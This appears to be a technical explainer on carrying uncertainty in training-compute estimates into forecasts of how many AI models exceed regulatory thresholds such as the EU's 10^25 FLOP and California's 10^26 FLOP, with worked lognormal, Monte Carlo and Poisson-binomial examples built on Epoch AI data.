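# How to carry uncertainty in training-compute estimates and efficiency trends into forecasts of how many AI models cross a threshold

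## What a threshold forecast is made of

A threshold forecast is an estimate of how many AI models will have used more than a fixed amount of training compute by some future date. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations computers perform to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is a different unit, which measures speed in operations per second. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to perform 10^25 operations, and ten thousand such chips would take a little under twelve days.

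Training-compute figures for real models are mostly estimates. The research organisation Epoch AI collects them in its Notable Models dataset, which covers models that are highly cited, costly, widely used, state of the art or historically important. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, use that dataset's figures of 5×10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, and 3.8×10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the largest of 2024. Their paper is one of the two published forecasts of model counts. They wrote it because a government that underestimates the count may lack the staff to enforce its rule, or may burden far more companies than it intended.

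### Why rules count operations

Lawmakers who write these rules use training compute as a proxy for what they care about, which is what a model can do. In a recital of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the legislators call cumulative training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Kumar and Manning treat a compute threshold as a first filter because compute correlates with capability and risk and is easier to quantify than the other inputs to AI development. Developers can also estimate a run's compute before starting it, which helps them know in advance whether a rule will cover them.

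The proxy becomes less accurate as algorithms improve, because later models can match earlier ones with less compute. A fixed compute threshold then no longer corresponds to the same level of capability. The recital therefore provides for adjusting the threshold over time.

The total also depends on which operations are counted. The EU recital includes pre-training, synthetic data generation, and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). California's definition covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, and does not mention synthetic data. One model can therefore have two defensible totals even if every operation's compute is known exactly.

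### The thresholds in late 2026

The lowest threshold now in force is the EU AI Act's, at 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (text of 27 July 2026), a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model in that class whatever its training compute, and it can amend the threshold. A count of models above 10^25 FLOP is therefore close to, but not identical to, the number of models in the class, and the threshold could change before a forecast's end date. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

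California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the copy of the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A state department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition.

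New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same 10^26 definition, including the clause on later fine-tuning, but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's statute page (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, also uses 10^26, but its sponsors were still rewriting it in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

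One federal threshold has been rescinded. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, singled out "controlled models" above 10^26 FLOP, and Kumar and Manning wrote their 10^26 forecast with it in mind. Within a month of their paper, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS stopped enforcing the rule but did not formally withdraw it, and in May 2026 the law firm Pillsbury (2026) still described it as legally in effect. The formal rescission came in an interim final rule on remote access to chips, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the interim rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Readers can still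 use the forecast for California's threshold, which is also 10^26 FLOP.

### From evidence to a future count

Forecasters can't observe how many models will cross a threshold, so they estimate the number in a series of steps, each of which introduces error.

| Step | What the analyst does | Error that enters |
|---|---|---|
| Single models | Estimates each model's compute from clues about chips, training time, model size and data | Factor error, partly independent and partly shared |
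| Count today | Adds up the models above the threshold | Wrong classification near the line; models missing from the dataset |
| Growth trend | Fits a line to the logarithm of compute over time and extends it | Uncertain slope, scatter around the line, a possible break in the trend |
| Efficiency trend, if the threshold stands for a capability | Estimates how fast the compute needed for a fixed performance falls | Uncertain rate, which may depend on the measure of performance |
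| Spreading rule | Decides how many models of each size the available compute will yield | Structural error: the rule may be wrong |
| Future count | Simulates releases and counts those above the threshold | Chance in individual releases, on top of all earlier errors |

A factor error is an error stated as a multiple, so "within a factor of 3" means between a third of the estimate and three times it. Such errors are common in estimates for single models because the evidence is indirect. The EU's Joint Research Centre, in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, distinguishes estimates based on the hardware from those based on the model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. If an analyst gets the number of chips wrong for one model and the length of training wrong for another, the errors are independent and partly cancel in a count. If the analyst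 assumes too high a working speed for every chip, all the hardware-based estimates are too high together, and adding more models does not remove this shared error.

Errors in the growth trend compound over time. Kumar and Manning cite growth in training compute of 4 to 5 times a year. Over four years, the lower rate multiplies compute by 256 and the higher rate by 625, so the results differ by a factor of 2.4. Over one year, they differ by a factor of 1.25, which is less than the error in the compute estimates for many individual models.

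A forecast of how many models will cross a legal threshold doesn't need the efficiency trend, because legal thresholds are amounts of training compute and a better algorithm does not move a model across them. A forecast of how many future models will be as capable as a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today does need the trend, and the trend's error adds to the forecast's uncertainty.

The spreading rule is perhaps the least familiar step. The same amount of compute can go into one very large run or a dozen medium-sized ones, so the count depends on how it is divided. Kumar and Manning divide a total compute budget among size classes, while Epoch AI, in a May 2025 forecast, sampled models at sizes below the largest run. The choice of rule has no error bar of its own, and comparing forecasts that use different rules is one of the few ways to see how much it matters.

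### The statistics, on one invented developer

Suppose a developer has released six large models, one a year. It publishes how much more compute each model took than the one before, but never the absolute amount. An outside analyst estimates that the latest model took 2×10^25 FLOP and is 90% sure that this is within a factor of 3 of the true figure. Will next year's model pass 10^26 FLOP?

The range runs from 6.7×10^24 to 6×10^25, so it extends 1.3×10^25 below the estimate and 4×10^25 above it. Writing it as "plus or minus 4×10^25" would allow negative compute. The range is symmetric in base-10 logarithms, because they turn multiplication into addition. The estimate becomes 25.30, and a factor of 3 in either direction becomes a step of log10(3), or 0.477.

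If the logarithm follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then the quantity itself follows a *lognormal distribution*. Its values are always positive, and it has a long tail on the high side. Ninety per cent of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, which gives the conversion for the analyst's range:

log standard deviation = log10(3) / 1.645 ≈ 0.29 orders of magnitude.

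An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The analyst has to state the coverage along with the factor, because if they had meant 95% instead of 90%, the divisor would be 1.96 and the result 0.24. The long tail also pulls the mean above the median, so "the expected compute" (here 2.5×10^25) differs from "the middle estimate" (2×10^25). Kumar and Manning use a lognormal for one of their inputs, the share of a year's training compute that goes to the largest model, with a median of about 16%.

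The developer's five published growth factors are 2.5, 5.0, 3.2, 6.3 and 4.0. Their base-10 logarithms are 0.4, 0.7, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.6, a factor of 4, with a standard deviation s of 0.158. These five numbers give two different ranges.

A *confidence interval* is a range for a fixed unknown, here the developer's underlying average rate of growth. If the yearly figures scatter normally and independently around that rate, the interval's half-width is t·s/√n, where n is 5 and t is 2.13, which is larger than 1.645 because five values give only a rough estimate of the scatter. The result is 0.6 ± 0.15, or growth between 2.8 and 5.6 times a year. A *prediction interval* is a range for a future observation, here next year's growth. It is wider because next year's figure will also scatter around the average. Its half-width is t·s·√(1 + 1/n), which gives 0.6 ± 0.37, or growth between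 1.7 and 9.3 times. With a hundred years of equally scattered data, the confidence interval would narrow to about ± 0.03, but the prediction interval would still be about ± 0.26.

A count forecast needs the prediction interval because it concerns something that hasn't happened yet. The literature doesn't consistently distinguish this from a confidence interval. Kumar and Manning call the same band a 90% confidence interval in one place and a 90% prediction interval in another. "Prediction interval" fits better, because their simulation draws individual models at random as well as varying the uncertain inputs.

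*Monte Carlo simulation* puts the pieces together. A computer draws a value for the latest model's compute from the lognormal distribution, draws a growth factor from a second lognormal as wide as the prediction interval, multiplies the two and records the result. It repeats this thousands of times. The median of the results comes out near 8×10^25 FLOP, and 90% of them fall between 2×10^25 and 3.2×10^26. That is a factor of 4 either way. The two input errors, factors of 3 and 2.3, would multiply to 7 if both always went wrong in the same direction at once, but they are independent, so on the logarithmic scale their squares add:

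√(0.477² + 0.369²) ≈ 0.60, and 10^0.60 ≈ 4.

In a case this simple, the formula makes the simulation unnecessary. Simulation is useful when there are many models, inputs that depend on one another, and a threshold that turns each compute figure into a yes or a no.

About 39% of the simulated models pass 10^26. A point forecast of 8×10^25 would have put the model below the threshold and added nothing to the count. With 1,000 repetitions, the 39% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. More repetitions reduce this error but don't correct a wrong growth rate or a badly chosen distribution.

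### 165 models, or 103 to 306

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the industry as a whole will have 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Across 1,000 runs of their simulation, the 5th percentile of the count was 103 and the 95th was 306, about three times as many.

An EU office that planned for 165 models would face more than 306, nearly twice its planned workload, in one simulated future out of twenty. The lower end of the range, 103, is below the 117 that Kumar and Manning give as their median for the end of 2027, so the low case amounts to a delay of more than a year. The upper end is 141 models above the median, while the lower end is only 62 below it. A planner who remembers only "165, give or take" will tend to assume the errors are equal on both sides and underprepare for the high counts.

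Kumar and Manning say that their medians, including the 165, lean towards a lower bound because the Notable Models dataset leaves out models that meet none of its criteria. Their 90% range covers uncertainty in the simulation's inputs, but they did not design it to cover those missing models.

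## Putting an error bar on one model's training compute

When a developer publishes no figure for a model's training compute, an analyst can estimate it from four kinds of evidence. Each kind has its own formula, and usually one input to the formula is much less certain than the rest.

| Evidence | Formula for training compute C | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and data | C ≈ 6 × N × D | Number of training tokens; for closed models, the parameters too |
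| Chips and time | C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation | Utilisation, and the peak speed if the numerical precision is unknown |
| Cost | C = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation | What the cost figure covers |
| Benchmark scores | Read C off a fitted curve of score against compute | The assumption that the model is as efficient as the models behind the curve |

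### The formulas and where they go wrong

In the first formula, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training, counting repeats. For each token, the forward pass, which turns input into a prediction, takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its July guidelines on general-purpose models, applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and gets 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

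The 6 is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the carbon emissions from training 5,227 open models, puts the usual range of this constant at 5 to 8. A wrong N can cause a much larger error. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so N has to be the number of *active* parameters, those used for a given token. For a model with a trillion parameters of which 50 billion are active, using the total would overstate the compute twentyfold. *Hugging Carbon* also multiplies by 1.5 for mixture-of-experts models to cover routing and communication. That correction makes sense for emissions but doesn't belong in a FLOP count, because a chip waiting for data uses electricity without doing arithmetic.

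The hardware formula includes utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Chips fall short of the peak because they wait for memory and for one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, gives 30% to 50% as typical of large runs. For runs on Nvidia's H800 chips, Epoch AI has elsewhere assumed lower values, 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of the time generating text.

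Chips run faster on lower-precision numbers, so a compute estimate based on chip time depends on the precision assumed. Epoch AI knew that training ImageGPT, OpenAI's 2020 image model, took roughly 2,500 V100 chip-days, but it had to assume 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation to reach its estimate of 8.1×10^21 FLOP. For MedBERT, it estimates that the unreported precision and chip settings could change the result by a factor of 4. Epoch prefers to count operations from the model's design when it has enough information.

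Estimates from cost carry both of these uncertainties, plus uncertainty about the price of chip time. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours, which on H100 chips at 40% utilisation gives about 2.1×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's assumed price range of $1.50 to $3.00 gives estimates from 1.4×10^25 to 2.8×10^25 FLOP, before accounting for uncertainty about the chips. The cost itself may also be uncertain. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had only comments suggesting "a few tens of millions of dollars", and estimated between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP.

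Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores by fitting an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. It does not apply the method to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which raise their scores by doing more computation when they answer. Researchers can't use the resulting estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

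### How the errors combine

Three of the four formulas are products, so on the logarithmic scale they are sums. For the hardware formula,

log C = log(chips) + log(seconds) + log(peak speed) + log(utilisation).

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a term for each pair of inputs that vary together. If σᵢ is the log standard deviation of input i, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the logarithms of inputs i and j, then

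σ² = Σ σᵢ² + 2 Σ ρᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ, with the second sum over each pair once.

For a quantity that the formula divides by, such as the price of a chip-hour, the correlations with the multiplied inputs change sign.

If the inputs are independent, the second term disappears and the squared errors add, as they did for the invented developer. This is called adding in quadrature. Suppose N and D are each known within a factor of 2. Independent errors give √(0.301² + 0.301²) = 0.426 on the log scale, or a factor of 2.7 in the compute. But an analyst who doesn't know D may set it at a fixed multiple of N. An error in N then enters twice, and the compute is uncertain by a factor of 4. If the two errors always ran in opposite directions, they would cancel.

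Wang and colleagues use a different rule, the first-order relative-error formula. It also adds in quadrature, but it works with relative errors instead of logarithms:

ΔC/C ≈ √( Σ (Δxᵢ/xᵢ)² ).

The two rules give nearly the same range for small errors, because a 10% change in a quantity changes its natural logarithm by about 0.1, but they diverge as the errors grow. The table shows the range for a product of two independent inputs, as a multiple of the estimate. In its first-order results, a factor of 2 counts as a relative error of 100%.

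| Error in each input | Adding logarithms | First-order formula |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.1 | 0.87 to 1.14 | 0.86 to 1.14 |
| Factor of 1.3 | 0.69 to 1.45 | 0.58 to 1.42 |
| Factor of 2 | 0.38 to 2.7 | −0.41 to 2.4 |
| Factor of 3 | 0.21 to 4.7 | −1.8 to 3.8 |

When both inputs are uncertain by a factor of 2, the first-order formula allows negative compute. Treating each error as 50%, because halving is a 50% decrease, avoids that but gives a range of 0.29 to 1.71 times the central estimate, which cuts off most of the upper tail. The formula fails because it drops the product of the errors. Doubling both inputs multiplies the compute by four, but the first-order expansion gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

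Wang and colleagues report total emissions of 60,000 ± 24,000 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. That 40% error is near the limit of what the formula can handle, and their estimates for single models are often further off. They compared their estimates with disclosed emissions for 292 models and, after dropping the highest and lowest 5% of the errors, found 82% of the estimates within a factor of 3. An analyst should use logarithms for errors larger than that.

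Adding logarithms gives one standard deviation, which describes the result fully only if the result is roughly lognormal. That assumption may fail if an input can take only two values, or if the total adds up separate stages of training, since the logarithm of a sum isn't the sum of the logarithms. Simulation is safer in these cases. The standard text in metrology, the science of measurement, is the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology published as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). Its Monte Carlo supplement gives separate conditions for applying the GUM's method to linear and non-linear models, and a procedure for checking that method's answer against a simulation. An analyst can do the same check on a compute estimate in a few lines of code.

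### One estimate worked through

Suppose a developer says only that it trained a model on "about 20,000" Nvidia H100 chips for "about three months". An analyst is 90% confident that the number of chips is within a factor of 1.25 of 20,000, and 90% confident that the training time is within a factor of 1.3 of 90 days. For utilisation, the analyst uses a 90% range of 20% to 60%. The midpoint of that range on a log scale is √(0.2 × 0.6), or about 35%, and each end is a factor of 1.73 away.

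The H100's peak speed is 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) described 8-bit training as emerging in May 2025 and possibly standard by around 2028. For a 2026 model, the analyst assigns even odds to 8-bit and 16-bit training, though this is little more than a guess.

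With 16-bit numbers the median is

20,000 × 7.78×10^6 s × 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s × 0.346 ≈ 5.3×10^25 FLOP.

The errors in chips, time and utilisation combine to a factor of 1.9, so the 90% range is 2.8×10^25 to 1.0×10^26. If training used 8-bit numbers, the estimate and both ends of its range double. A simulation that mixes the two cases gives a median of 7.5×10^25 and a 90% range of 3.2×10^25 to 1.8×10^26, a factor of about 2.4 either side of the median.

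| Input | Log standard deviation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.151 | 44% |
| Utilisation | 0.145 | 40% |
| Training time | 0.069 | 9% |
| Number of chips | 0.059 | 7% |

Knowing the numerical precision used in training would remove almost half of the variance, while a perfect count of the chips would barely narrow the range. The precision could also determine how a regulator should treat the model. Both the Commission and Epoch AI count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so the model has a 6% chance of exceeding 10^26 FLOP if it used 16-bit numbers and a 56% chance if it used 8-bit numbers. If the two are equally likely, the chance is 31%.

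The calculation so far treats utilisation as independent of precision. This is doubtful, because a run described as 8-bit usually still does some of its work at higher precision and so may reach a smaller fraction of the 8-bit peak. If 8-bit runs achieved only three quarters of the utilisation of 16-bit runs, the chance of exceeding 10^26 would fall from 31% to 17%. The shape of the utilisation distribution matters less. Spreading utilisation evenly between 20% and 60% would raise its median to 40% and the estimate by about 15%.

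### Testing estimates made from benchmark scores

The hardware estimate depends on the analyst's own ranges, but the benchmark method can be tested directly. Epoch AI did this with leave-one-out cross-validation, leaving out one model of known compute at a time, fitting the curves to the rest and estimating the missing model's compute. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

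| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama-3 family, smallest | 7.2×10^23 | 3.5×10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama-3 family, middle | 6.3×10^24 | 2.0×10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
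| Llama-3 family, largest | 3.8×10^25 | 4.6×10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The range of 1.1 to 5.0 describes the size of the error in either direction. The root mean square of the seven log errors, 0.36, can serve as a log standard deviation. If the error is lognormal, 90% of estimates should fall within a factor of about 3.9 of the true value, or closer to 5 after allowing for the small number of tests.

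The test has only seven estimates, covering six models, because the largest Llama appears twice. Its estimate rose from 2.6×10^25 to 4.6×10^25 FLOP when Epoch also removed the smaller models in its family from the fit, so the result depends a good deal on which models are used to fit the curve. It was also the only model in the test above 10^25 FLOP. More importantly, the test covers only models with known compute, while analysts need the method for models from secretive developers. If those developers have better algorithms, their models score higher for the same compute, and the method overestimates the compute of all of them. Epoch tried to limit this error by fitting only to models at least as efficient as the Llama-3 family. It declined to use the method on Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later release, for the same reason.

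### Epoch AI's accuracy labels

Most analysts take their figures from Epoch's database, which labels every record by accuracy. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes "Confident" records as accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" ones within a factor of 30. The documentation defines these ranges as 90% confidence intervals, but uses 31 instead of 30. Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates that definition to June 2024. The base-10 log standard deviations are therefore 0.29, 0.61 and 0.91. A Speculative estimate of 3×10^25 has a 90% interval from just under 10^24 to just under 10^27, which includes both the EU's threshold and California's.

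Epoch gives each record one label, based on the least certain of its training compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute can be better known than the label suggests. "Confident" also includes figures that the developer reported directly, for which a factor of 3 is far too wide. Using the labels unadjusted in a simulation will therefore give some models too much error.

On its page of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI uses another set of labels, "High-precision", "Low-precision" and "Speculative", with no numerical definition. These don't match the first set in order. Epoch's documentation cites GPT-4 as an example of the evidence behind a Speculative estimate, yet the page labels GPT-4 Low-precision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also Low-precision, although its stated range is only a factor of 3 either side of the estimate. Eight of the ten entries marked Speculative have no compute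 figure, only an argument that the model is probably above the threshold.

The second set seems to be based on the kind of evidence behind each estimate. High-precision entries mostly rest on reported totals or on known parameters and data, and Low-precision ones mostly on benchmarks, costs or second-hand reports. For a Low-precision entry based on benchmarks, the leave-one-out test supports a 90% error bar of a factor of 4 or 5. A Speculative entry without a figure has no estimate to put an error bar on, so it needs a probability of being above the threshold.

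### Measurement error and disagreement over what counts

Better data would narrow all of the errors so far, but it wouldn't settle which operations belong in the total.

Epoch's main figure covers pre-training, including that of any base model, and fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column. The Commission's rule for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk is broader. Providers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, in particular everything that went directly into updating its parameters, including during reinforcement learning. A provider that generates private synthetic data must also count the compute used to generate samples it discarded, so if it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100.

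The Commission doesn't count compute used for generating publicly accessible synthetic data, testing the finished model, or running exploratory or failed experiments that only informed the staff. It also excludes compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning. When a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's outputs (distillation), the large model's training compute doesn't count toward the smaller model's total.

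These choices can decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. A hypothetical model that used 8×10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 3×10^24 for generating private synthetic data and 1×10^24 for reinforcement learning updates is below 10^25 on pre-training alone, but at 1.2×10^25 under the Commission's rule. The two totals use different definitions of training compute, so an analyst shouldn't widen the error bar to cover both. It is clearer to pick the definition that fits the rule in question or to run the forecast once for each.

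The choice of formula can also change what counts as training compute without the analyst noticing. An estimate from parameters and pre-training tokens omits compute used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. One based on a cluster's total running time counts everything the chips did, including failed runs that the Commission excludes. It may also use the wrong utilisation rate. At the midpoints of Epoch's H800 ranges, utilisation is 25% for pre-training and 12.5% for reinforcement learning. If a cluster split its time equally between the two, assuming 25% throughout would overstate the total by a third.

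The Commission lets providers use any method to estimate training compute, as long as they document their assumptions and uncertainties and the result is, in their best judgement, accurate within 30% of the reported estimate. The guidelines don't give a probability for the 30% margin, so it isn't directly comparable with Epoch's 90% intervals, but it is much tighter than a factor of 3. With a 30% margin, a model reported at between 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 FLOP could have a true compute on either side of the EU threshold.

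A provider that knows its own utilisation can meet this margin, but an estimate that relies on an assumed utilisation may not. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its two hardware-based examples. If those runs had achieved 30%, the bottom of Epoch's typical range, their true compute would be 40% below the estimates and outside the margin.

### Shared and independent errors

An error bar on one model doesn't show how the error relates to errors in other models, and a count depends on both. Suppose each model's log error is the sum of a shared part, the same for all models, and an independent part of its own. If their standard deviations are σₛ and σᵤ, the average log error over k models has variance

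σₛ² + σᵤ²/k.

Only the independent part of the error shrinks as k grows. With σₛ = 0.15 and σᵤ = 0.25, the 90% range for a single model is a factor of 3 either way. For the average error over 30 models, it is still a factor of 1.8. If all of the error were independent, it would be a factor of 1.2.

Shared errors arise mostly where an analyst uses one assumption to fill in missing data for many models. Epoch AI estimates missing utilisation rates from comparable models of the same period. In its H800 calculations, it also used the 16-bit peak speed unless the developer specifically reported 8-bit training. If more developers adopt 8-bit training without announcing it, estimates made that way will all be too low. Wang and colleagues treat every unidentified GPU as an Nvidia A100, which can also push many estimates in the same direction. Benchmark-based estimates made from the same set of curves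 all share any errors in those curves.

Some errors carry over from one model to another because analysts base new estimates on earlier ones. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 took 40% of GPT-4's compute, and Epoch started from its own uncertain figure for GPT-4 to estimate Inflection-2.5's compute. Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4 similarly relies on its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A simulation that draws these errors independently will understate the uncertainty in the total.

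Analysts have to rely on shared assumptions more often when developers disclose less. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), only 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023 have a known compute figure. On Epoch's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, none of the entries from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is rated High-precision, and the later ones, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often have no figure. Error bars for the frontier models of 2026 will probably be wide unless those developers have become more open. Analysts also can't use Epoch's benchmark method for reasoning models.

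EU regulators can demand the figures from providers. But the Commission has promised not to disclose trade secrets and confidential business information it obtains through supervision, so public forecasts may have to keep using the wider ranges.

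## Counting the models above a threshold today

The simplest way to count models above a threshold is to compare each model's compute estimate with it. Epoch AI did this in mid-2025 and found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. This method gives every model the same weight, however close its estimate is to the threshold. Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6×10^26 FLOP, would still be above 10^25 if the estimate were 40 times too high. Even a tiny error could change which side Inflection-2 falls on, since its estimate is 1.0×10^25. Six of the 25 models on the list with numerical estimates are between 1.0 and 1.2×10^25.

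### Replacing yes or no with a probability

Let C be a model's estimated compute, T the threshold and s the log standard deviation of the estimate. If the error is lognormal, the probability that the model's true compute exceeds the threshold is

p = Φ((log10 C − log10 T) / s).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The expression inside it is the distance from the threshold to the estimate, measured in standard deviations. GPT-4's estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP is 0.32 orders of magnitude above the EU's threshold. The probability that GPT-4 exceeds the threshold is therefore 87% if the estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3 (s = 0.29), and 70% if it is accurate only to within a factor of 10 (s = 0.61). An estimate exactly at the threshold gives 50%, whatever its error bar.

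The expected count is Σp, the sum of each model's probability p of being above the threshold. If the errors in the compute estimates are independent across models, the count follows a *Poisson-binomial distribution*, which describes the number of successes in independent trials whose chances of success can differ. Its variance is Σp(1 − p). A model adds the most variance, 0.25, when its probability is 50%, and almost none when it is almost certainly above or below the threshold.

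An analyst can compute the whole distribution by adding one model at a time. Before any models, the count is zero with probability 1. Adding a model with probability p changes the chance of a count of k to

new P(k) = (1 − p) × old P(k) + p × old P(k − 1).

After the last model, the 5th and 95th percentiles give the 90% range.

### The calculation on Epoch AI's list

The list's precision labels have no numerical ranges, so the calculation below uses the main database's factors of 3, 10 and about 30, at 90% coverage. It also assumes that the errors are independent, lognormal and centred on the estimates.

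| Label | Models with an estimate | Log standard deviation | Expected number above 10^25 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | 0.29 | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| Low-precision | 14 | 0.61 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| Speculative | 2 | 0.91 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| All | 25 | | 19.0 | 3.9 |

The expected count is 19, with a standard deviation of 2.0 and a 90% range of 16 to 22. The six models closest to the threshold contribute 3.2 to the expected count but account for 38% of the variance. Under these assumptions, the chance that all 25 models are really above 10^25 FLOP is about 1 in 1,800.

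The borrowed ranges are probably too wide for many of the models. With a factor of 1.5 for High-precision estimates and 4 for Low-precision ones, the expected count rises to 20.8 and the standard deviation falls to 1.7. Better data about models well above the line would push their probabilities towards 1, but it wouldn't help much with models like Inflection-2. Its developer reported 1.0×10^25 FLOP, so whether it counts could depend on rounding. Epoch AI counts models with *at least* 10^25 FLOP, while the EU's presumption applies to models with *more* than that.

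The developer's comparison of Inflection-2.5 with GPT-4 implies 8.4×10^24 FLOP of training compute, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI raised the estimate to 1.0×10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperforms Inflection-2, and Epoch assumed it therefore took at least as much compute. The errors in the two models' estimates are therefore not independent, and a simulation should sample them jointly.

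### Models left out of the sum

An expected count of 19 underestimates how many models are above 10^25 FLOP. The calculation includes only models estimated at or above that threshold, so allowing for error can only lower the count. It leaves out some models that are above the threshold but have estimates below it or no estimate.

Eight of the 33 listed models have no compute figure: GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' computing resources. If the analyst gives each an 85% chance of exceeding the threshold, the eight models add 6.8 to the expected count.

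Epoch AI also found 22 models that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. For some, the confidence interval overlaps 10^25 FLOP. For others, there was too little information for an estimate, but their leaderboard rankings and their developers' resources suggested that they might be above the threshold. The video generators Kling and Seedance are in this group.

If the top of a model's 90% interval just touches the threshold, the model has a 5% chance of being above it. If its estimate is just under the threshold, the chance is nearly 50%. The 22 models therefore add between 1 and 11 to the expected count. If we guess 20% for each, they add 4.4 and bring the total to 30.2. That is close to the original 33 because the models wrongly included and those wrongly left out roughly cancel. An analyst who switched from yes-or-no counting to probabilities but left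 out the 22 would get 25.8, a worse answer than the original count.

### Adding a shared error

The calculation so far treats all errors as independent, but most of the Low-precision estimates rest on shared assumptions about developers that disclose little.

The test of benchmark-based estimates gives some idea of how large a shared error could be. The seven estimates were on average 1.4 times the true values (geometric mean), with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.6. The test is too small to show that the method is biased or to rule out a shared error of more than a factor of 2.

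Suppose that all estimates not rated High-precision share an error that has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 in either direction. A simulation draws this error once per run, applies it to all of those estimates, and then draws a separate error for each model. The separate error has to shrink to keep each model's total uncertainty the same. For a Low-precision model, the log standard deviation of 0.61 splits into a shared 0.29 and a separate 0.53, because 0.29² + 0.53² ≈ 0.61². Each model's probability of being above the threshold stays the same, so the expected count does too.

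| Models included | Expected count | 90% range, independent errors | 90% range, with shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 with estimates | 19.0 | 16 to 22 | 14 to 23 |
| All 33 on the list | 25.8 | 22 to 29 | 19 to 31 |
| The 33 and the 22 borderline models | 30.2 | 25 to 35 | 19 to 41 |

The last two rows assume that the models without figures and the borderline models also share the error. With all 55 models included, the shared error more than doubles the width of the range. The expected count falls to about 20 if the shared assumptions make estimates three times too high, and rises to about 40 if they make them three times too low. The borderline models matter most because a common upward revision would move many of them above the threshold at once.

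The result depends heavily on the size of the shared error. If that error had a log standard deviation of 0.15 (a factor of about 1.8 at 90% coverage), the range for the 55 models would be about 23 to 37.

### Why noise pushes more models up than down

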